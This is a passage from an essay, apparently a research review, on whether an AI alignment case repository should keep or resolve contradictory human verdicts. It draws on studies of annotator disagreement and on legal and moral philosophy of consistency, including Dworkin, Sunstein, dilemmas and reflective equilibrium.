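Training on problems with one right answer may be part of the cause. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models trained on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. The data covered hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. On items where raters were closely divided, the reasoning models came closer to the human split than the chat models did in only 9 of 50 matched comparisons.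 Most of the sampled explanations from the reasoning models assumed that everybody would apply the guidelines the same way.

Even the best results were modest. On every closely divided item, between a third and a half of the raters were in the minority, so always guessing 50–50 on these items would have been off by at most 17 points. The best language model's average error was more than 17 points on three of the five datasets. Small models trained on thousands of human votes beat the language models on four of the five.

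The 2025 competition shows that predicting individual labels depends heavily on knowing the judges. On the sentence pairs that Weber-Genzel and colleagues' four annotators had labelled and explained, the best system had an error rate of 12%, compared with 35% for always guessing the most common label. On an irony dataset with 506 raters and nine languages, the winner's error rate was 29%, compared with 32% for the same guessing method. Every rater in the tests had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the systems would predict a new judge's labels.

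Models are particularly bad at predicting the disagreements that are most important to find in a repository. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports a moderate correlation between predicted and actual disagreement, but items that divided raters into opposing camps were the hardest to predict, and the models often underestimated the disagreement on them. On the Arabic comments, models trained on soft labels were only slightly better at identifying contested items than a simple method based on word frequencies. These predictions can help a developer choose which cases to send to more judges, but they are a poor substitute for the judges' actual votes.

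### One reply for each user

However many views the repository preserves, the assistant has to send each user a single reply. If it always gives the most popular answer, soft labels will seldom change what it does, because a 60–40 split and a 98–2 split lead to the same reply. This may be why most of the experiments found better probabilities but little or no gain in accuracy. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for emotions. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) reports an exception in models that look for arguments with an unstated part. With soft labels, the model found 71% of the most disputed kind, up from 61%, though the researchers call this result preliminary.

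The votes become more useful when one mistake is worse than another. Suppose each judge who prefers a specific answer rates the harm of an unnecessary referral as 1, and each judge who prefers referral rates the harm of a risky answer as 3. If 60 of 100 judges prefer a specific answer and 40 prefer referral, the total harm is 120 (40 × 3) for a specific answer and 60 for a referral. The assistant should refer the user, even though most judges would not. With an 80–20 split, the totals are 60 and 80, and it should give the specific answer. A majority label would lead to a specific answer both times. The developer can't get the 3 from the votes alone, so they have to ask the judges how serious each mistake would be, or choose a figure and publish it.

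Sometimes the dissenters' reasons suggest a better reply than either verdict. The ten people who chose referral in Case 1 were worried that the user couldn't correct a wrong filing in time. The assistant could ask how many days remain before the deadline and whether the user can reach a lawyer by then. If there are two weeks left, some of the ten might accept a specific answer.

Nobody seems to have tested whether an assistant that uses stored votes in these ways serves people better than one that follows majority verdicts. A developer could test this by showing new judges both assistants' replies to the same disputed questions, without saying which is which, and recording which reply each judge prefers and how many judges find each reply unacceptable.

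## Whether inconsistency is a defect or a record of moral disagreement

A developer who has stored every vote still has to decide whether a contradiction between verdicts needs fixing. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about this, mostly with courts and individual people in mind. Their arguments often seem to conflict when they are about different things. For example, an assistant's answers can be consistent even if the verdicts in its repository are not.

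### Consistent answers and a consistent record

The most familiar argument for removing contradictions is that people in relevantly similar situations should get the same treatment, and contradictory verdicts lead to different treatment.

The first premise is hard to deny, since the user in Case 2 had the stronger claim to a specific answer, yet only the user in Case 1 got one. But the second premise is true only if the contradiction affects what users receive. If the assistant refers every user with a near deadline because the panel outranks the crowd, it treats those users alike even though both verdicts stay on file. The argument is also no reason to prefer either verdict, since answering all of these users would be just as consistent as referring them all.

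A second argument is that people need to predict decisions. A user who gets a specific answer on Monday and a referral on Tuesday can't plan around either. Here too, a published rule for choosing between the verdicts would be enough if the assistant follows it, but that is a bigger assumption for a language model than for a judge. Yao and colleagues found that recorded verdicts shifted models' decisions even when the prompt told them to apply written criteria. A developer who shows a model the whole repository or trains it on everything may be unable to keep the contradictions out of the model's answers. It seems safer to keep the full record for people and give the model a consistent selection from it.

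A third argument is that a contradictory record lets the decider pick whichever precedent it prefers. The company can cite Case 2 to users who complain that the assistant won't help them, and Case 1 to a regulator who complains about risky advice. Each citation would be accurate but wouldn't explain the company's policy.

Withdrawing one of the contradictory verdicts would stop users of the repository from picking whichever precedent they prefer, but whoever withdraws it makes that choice for everyone. This is an improvement if they do it openly and give reasons, but quietly deleting the verdict would hide the choice more than leaving the contradiction in place.

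Replacing the cases with a broad principle could give the decider even more freedom. Caputo discusses an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the 1927 decision *Buck v. Bell*, in which the US Supreme Court let Virginia sterilise a woman against her will. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes drew an analogy with compulsory vaccination. Sunstein thinks Holmes really reasoned from a very general principle of public welfare, without testing it against narrower principles that would also explain the earlier cases.

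### Speaking with one voice

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Law's Empire* (1986) that a political community should act on one coherent set of principles, as a person of integrity would. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, mention his example of a "checkerboard" law, an ordinance that bans racial segregation on buses but permits it in restaurants. In an evenly divided town, this compromise would give each side half of what it wanted, and opponents of segregation might prefer it to no ban. Many people still feel that something is wrong with such a law beyond the segregation it permits, which Dworkin explains by arguing that no principle could justify both halves.

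An assistant would also be a checkerboard if it gave specific answers to 60% of users and referrals to the other 40% to match public opinion. Integrity also rules out inconsistencies that the formal tests could miss. For example, a program comparing factors might find no conflict between a rule for buses and a rule for restaurants, because the settings differ.

It makes sense to hold the assistant's answers to this standard, because users deal with one product and one company is responsible for it. The judges behind the repository are harder to treat as a single agent. Kornhauser and Sager argue that groups cannot achieve perfect integrity, because majority votes on the reasons can support a different outcome from the one the majority votes for, as in the discursive dilemma.

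Kornhauser and Sager (1986) distinguish consistency from coherence. A court whose judges are each consistent will be consistent too, but it may not be coherent, because coherence also depends on whether the judges have compatible ideas of what makes a body of law coherent. So even a fixed panel that votes on every case could produce verdicts that no single set of principles explains. An editor would have to change the verdicts to make them coherent, and the finished repository would then follow the editor's principles.

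### Correcting a judgment by comparing cases

The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe moral consistency reasoning, in which people change a moral judgment because they notice they have judged a similar case differently. Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, recounts their main example. During the German occupation of Norway, a resistance fighter named Jan Baalsrud collapsed at a family's door. The mother felt sorry for Jan but told her family they had to hand him over, because the Nazis would murder them if they found out. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were in Jan's position. The thought of that family giving up Marius repelled her. She could see no morally relevant difference between the two young men, and changed her mind about Jan.

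Campbell and Kumar call her two judgments practically inconsistent, meaning that they would have required incompatible actions if the two cases had been the same. The judgments did not logically contradict each other, because they concerned different people.

Paulo sets out the process in five steps, using Peter Singer's comparison between a child drowning in a nearby pond and a child starving in a distant country.

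1. People react quickly to each case. Many feel a duty to save the drowning child but not the starving one.
2. They look for a difference that could justify this, such as distance.
3. If distance doesn't seem morally relevant, the inconsistency bothers them and they want to resolve it.
4. They either revise the judgment that seems less tenable or think of another difference, for example that many other people could help the starving child.
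5. They test the new difference on a new case, such as a pond surrounded by people who do nothing, and start again.

The last two steps closely resemble distinguishing a precedent and then testing the distinction on other cases.

This argument favours keeping a contradiction at least until the judges have looked at it, even though it treats contradictions as signs of a mistake that people can find and correct. People can correct the mistake only if they see both judgments. A program that withdrew Case 1 automatically would remove the comparison that might have changed somebody's mind.

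*Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports how well such comparisons work. In the main experiment, 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale, then rated them again. In the first round, 62% of pairs got two different ratings, though the gap in those pairs averaged only about 1.7 points. The researchers added up each person's gaps to get an inconsistency score from 0 to 25. The average score fell from 5.11 to 3.68 among people who saw the cases separately both times, and from 5.10 to 2.98 among those who saw each pair on one screen the second time. Showing people their earlier ratings and asking whether they were consistent did not clearly help further.

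Many inconsistencies remained, including some that people had openly acknowledged. A second reviewer may help. In *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, Luptáková, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with samples representative of the UK population and found that people notice this kind of inconsistency more easily in others. A developer could therefore ask crowd workers and the panel to review pairs of each other's verdicts.

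None of this shows that the revised judgments are better. Marius's mother could also have become consistent by deciding that the Oslo family should surrender her son. *You're allowed to be inconsistent*, a post on the blog Minding Our Way, gives an example of what it calls false consistency. Carol says that a homeless person who steals $10,000 from a middle-class family should get five years in prison. She is then asked about a banker who steals $10 million. She is inclined to say about ten years, but remembers her first answer and says life. If she had heard about the banker first, she might have given both much lighter sentences.

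Even professional philosophers' judgments can depend on the order in which they consider cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*. This supports another argument for tolerating contradictions, that early consistency can entrench a mistake. If every verdict in the invented repository had bound all later judges, the crowd's January verdict would have required the panel to choose a specific answer in Case 2. If the panel had decided first, the crowd would have had to choose referral in Case 1. In either order, the record would never have included the second group's view.

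Judges can restore consistency without entrenching an early mistake if they are really free to revise the earlier verdict instead of the later one. The danger of entrenchment is therefore a reason to collect verdicts independently and compare them afterwards, but it is a weak reason to leave a contradiction in place once the judges have compared the cases and agree on which verdict was wrong.

### Facts, preferences and values

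Suppose the crowd believes courts usually let people correct a late filing, and the panel believes they rarely do. At least one of them is wrong, and court records could show which. Respecting both views has no benefit, but the entry should still show what the mistaken group believed.

Preferences are different, as Kornhauser and Sager illustrate with three friends choosing a restaurant. Patricia wants to go to a bistro because she thinks its food is better. Lisa wants to go to a rib restaurant for the same reason. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but wants the bistro because it is close. Most of the friends think food should decide, and most think the ribs are better, yet it would be bizarre to overrule the two who want the bistro. Lisa also doesn't have to reconsider her preference when she learns that Patricia's is different, because a preference, unlike a judgment, can't be wrong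 by a standard that doesn't depend on the speaker.

The questions Feng and colleagues planned to ask crowd workers mix preferences with judgments. Rating how appropriate a response seems to them is close to stating a preference, while rating how likely it is to harm other people is a judgment. Opposite ratings from two workers are much more worrying for harm than for appropriateness.

Disagreements about values are the hardest to classify. Two people may accept the same facts about late filings and still disagree about how much risk an adult should be free to take. Unlike Lisa, each thinks the other is mistaken, but no court record will settle the question. The main argument for keeping both verdicts is that reasonable people disagree about values. A single verdict puts one group's view in place of everyone's, and readers of the repository can't tell that anybody chose between competing views.

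The assistant has to send one answer, so one view will prevail in that answer whatever the repository contains. But if the repository records both verdicts, people can see whose view lost and ask for a new decision, which they can't do if the entry looks unanimous.

### Whether two opposite verdicts can both stand

Another reason to preserve contradictory verdicts is that values can conflict, even within one careful judge. In a moral dilemma, a person ought to do each of two things but can't do both. The best-known example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who felt obliged both to stay with his mother and to leave and fight the Nazis.

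The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus denied that dilemmas show the principles behind them to be inconsistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, Marcus counted a set of rules as consistent if people could obey all of them in at least one possible world. The rules "answer settled questions specifically" and "refer users whose deadline is near" conflict for some users, but anyone could follow both in a world without court deadlines, so they are consistent by this definition.

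The encyclopedia points out that this is little help to someone who has to act. A defence lawyer must keep a client's secrets and also be candid with the court. These duties don't conflict in a world where clients never commit perjury, but a lawyer whose client has just committed it still can't fulfil both. Marcus's definition is also so lenient that it would count "always answer users with a near deadline" and "never answer users with a near deadline" as consistent, since a world without deadlines satisfies both. The definition shows that principles can conflict without being inconsistent, but it is a weak defence of two opposite verdicts on the same facts.

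Opponents of dilemmas also have an argument from logic. Applied to the assistant, it runs as follows:

1. The assistant ought to give a specific answer.
2. It ought to withhold one and refer the user.
3. It can't do both.
4. If it ought to do each of two things, it ought to do both.
5. If it ought to do something, it can do it.

The first, second and fourth statements imply that the assistant ought to do both. The fifth then implies that it can, which contradicts the third. Some philosophers avoid the contradiction by rejecting the fourth or fifth statement. Others argue, as *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* (1978) does, that an adequate moral theory must rule out genuine dilemmas, so the first two statements can't both be true.

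The dispute over whether moral dilemmas exist has limited bearing on a repository. Those who deny that they exist usually say that when two duties are equally strong, the person should do one or the other, so a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning people is right to save either. Two judges could then give opposite verdicts on an evenly balanced case, and neither would be mistaken. Canavotto's rule for inconsistent precedents gives the same result when it allows either decision.

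Equally balanced arguments don't explain Cases 1 and 2, though. If the arguments in Case 1 were exactly equal, naming the state should have tipped Case 2 towards a specific answer. One possible explanation comes from Joseph Raz, who argued that some options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. A small improvement to one might then not make it better than the other. If specific answers and referrals are incommensurable, either reply might be permissible in both cases.

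The formal tests treat each verdict as ranking one side's factors above the other's, so they exclude the possibility that more than one response was acceptable in each case. But if the votes show that the crowd would also have accepted a referral in Case 1, and that the panel would also have accepted a specific answer in Case 2, there is no contradiction to repair.

Comparing cases helps little with a real dilemma. Sartre's student must choose between caring for his mother and joining the resistance. Paulo argues that moral consistency reasoning doesn't cover this choice, because the student hasn't judged two similar cases differently. In a repository, the student's question would be one case with a split vote.

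### Agreement without a shared theory

People can also agree about cases while disagreeing about why. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. For example, people can support the same endangered species law because they think humans have duties to nature, because the species keep ecosystems stable, or because a rare plant might supply a medicine. Sunstein thinks judges should use the lowest level of abstraction that will decide the case. This lets them decide quickly and avoid needlessly attacking one another's deepest commitments.

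Sunstein quotes Justice Stephen Breyer on the US Sentencing Commission to show what happens when people try to reason from first principles. The commission relied on past sentencing practice because its members could not work out a rational system that way. There were good arguments on all sides, and Breyer suggested that anyone who asked friends to rank crimes by deserved punishment would get lists that didn't match.

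A developer who demands one theory for the whole repository could destroy existing agreements. Suppose nearly everyone agrees that an AI should refer a child who asks about a court deadline, some because children can't judge the risk and others because a parent should be involved. If the entry must give one official reason, they can now argue about which reason to give, and those whose reason is left out may stop supporting the verdict.

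This is a strong argument against unnecessary theory but a much weaker defense of contradictory verdicts. The agreements Sunstein describes are about outcomes, and judges who reach contradictory verdicts disagree about outcomes. As Caputo explains, Sunstein also thinks that particular judgments count as true in law only once people have made them cohere with one another.

The argument does suggest how to handle a contradiction. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), Sunstein observes that people who disagree about an abstraction often move to something more particular. Reviewers of Cases 1 and 2 could first ask how many days each user had left. They would need to discuss the value of personal freedom only if the details didn't explain the different verdicts.

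### When a principle and a stored verdict collide

If the developer's rules required a referral whenever a deadline was near, the verdict in Case 1 would break them. The developer would then have to decide whether to withdraw the verdict or rewrite the rule.

The best-known answer is reflective equilibrium, a method that Nelson Goodman described for logic in the 1950s and John Rawls later applied to justice. People go back and forth between principles and verdicts about particular cases, revising whichever they have less reason to believe, until the two fit together. In the "wide" version, they also consider background theories and facts, such as how courts treat late filings.

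To test the deadline rule, the developer would look at other cases. A case where the user can't reach a lawyer before the deadline is a serious problem for the rule, because a referral would leave that user without help. If most judges are confident that this user should get an answer, the rule needs an exception. The developer could then ask whether the exception also covers Case 1.

Rawls excluded judgments that people make hesitantly, while upset, or when they stand to gain from the answer. By this standard, a verdict that a crowd worker gave in a few seconds has little weight against a well-tested rule. The developer's preference for referrals is also suspect, because referrals reduce its legal risk.

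Many philosophers give particular cases more weight than Rawls's even-handed method suggests. Paulo quotes Frances Kamm's advice not to dismiss judgments about cases as errors merely because they conflict with a simple or plausible principle. But he notes that the starting judgments must not conflict with each other, or it is unclear what the principles have to fit. Cases 1 and 2 therefore can't both be starting points, and the judges would have to compare them first or set both aside.

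Two careful people may also reach different equilibria, one with principles that favour specific answers and the other with principles that favour referral. The method can make each person's views consistent without resolving their disagreement.

### Caputo's use of legal theory

Caputo compares Dworkin's theory of judging to Constitutional AI, an alignment method in which written principles guide the feedback that trains a model, and Sunstein's theory to aligning AI with case repositories. Feng and colleagues cite Sunstein's work.

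In Caputo's account, Dworkin's ideal judge first discards any theory that doesn't fit most of the important precedents, then chooses the remaining theory that shows the law in its best moral light. The fit need not be perfect, so the judge can still decide when the record is contradictory. Two theories fit the invented repository equally well.

| Theory | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
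| Refer whenever a deadline is near | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits |
| Answer if the law is settled, unless a minor is involved | Fits | Doesn't fit | Fits |

The second step would have to decide between them, and it depends on what the judge thinks is just and fair. Caputo acknowledges that the result is hard to predict from outside, and quotes Dworkin's concession that such choices become "a matter of feel or instinct rather than analysis".

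Caputo therefore proposes combining principles and cases. People would first choose principles, then judge cases that a model had written to illustrate them. When people who started from different principles gave the same verdict, the case would become a fixed point for the model. This is a practical way to find incompletely theorised agreements. Caputo's method would also reduce the influence of experts. In Feng and colleagues' design, experts decide which facts to vary and may leave out facts that matter to other groups.

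The proposal is less helpful when people give opposite verdicts, because those cases produce no fixed point. For conflicts between values, Caputo recommends higher-order principles, including protection for minorities, whose views majority-based training tends to leave out. This follows Dworkin's view that majority opinion should usually prevail but count for less when serious rights are at stake. Someone would still have to decide whether a referral near a deadline affects a user's rights or is only an inconvenience, and the crowd and the panel could disagree about that too. Caputo calls for experiments to test which of these ideas work.

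### What remains in dispute

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each argument covers.

| Argument | Answers or record? | One judge or several? | What kind of question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat like cases alike | Answers | Both | Any |
| Make decisions predictable | Answers, and any record the model learns from | Both | Any |
| Prevent picking of precedents | Record, unless a published rule chooses | Both | Any |
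| Speak with one voice | Answers | One assistant, however many judges | Mainly values |
| Correct mistakes by comparison | Record | One judge, or several who agree on one of the cases | Facts and values, but not borderline cases |
| Show whose view prevailed | Record | Several | Values |
| Allow for genuine dilemmas | Record | Both | Values and borderline cases |
| Protect agreement without theory | Reasons in the record | Several | Mainly values |
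| Avoid entrenching early mistakes | Record, while verdicts are still coming in | Both | Any |

A developer can satisfy many of the arguments for both removal and preservation by having the AI answer consistently while keeping the conflicting verdicts on file, because most arguments for removal concern the AI's answers and most arguments for preservation concern the record. This takes very little effort in borderline cases, where either answer is acceptable and the developer only has to choose one and keep to it.

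Supporters of removal can reply that this compromise is unstable. People keep records to use them, so sooner or later somebody will retrieve the losing verdict or train a model on it. Users who get the wrong answer as a result won't know that a contradiction caused it, so they can't complain about the contradiction. A single published standard, even a flawed one, at least gives critics something definite to challenge.

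Supporters of preservation can reply that somebody has to set that standard. If informed judges have compared the cases and still disagree, whoever makes the record consistent is taking a side. Later judges will see a settled question and have less reason to reopen it, and people whose view was rejected will find it harder to show that it was ever a serious option.

They also disagree about whether one assistant may apply different standards to different groups. A legal-aid charity's users might always get referrals while everyone else gets specific answers. A follower of Dworkin could see this as a checkerboard. But Dworkin's argument concerns a single political community, and a model's users may not form one. If they don't, the two policies are no more inconsistent than the laws of two countries.

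The deepest disagreement is about whether every moral question has one right answer. If so, a real contradiction between verdicts proves that somebody made a mistake, which is worth continuing to look for. Otherwise, there may be no mistake to find. Asking the judges again can show whether they still disagree, but not whether one side is wrong.
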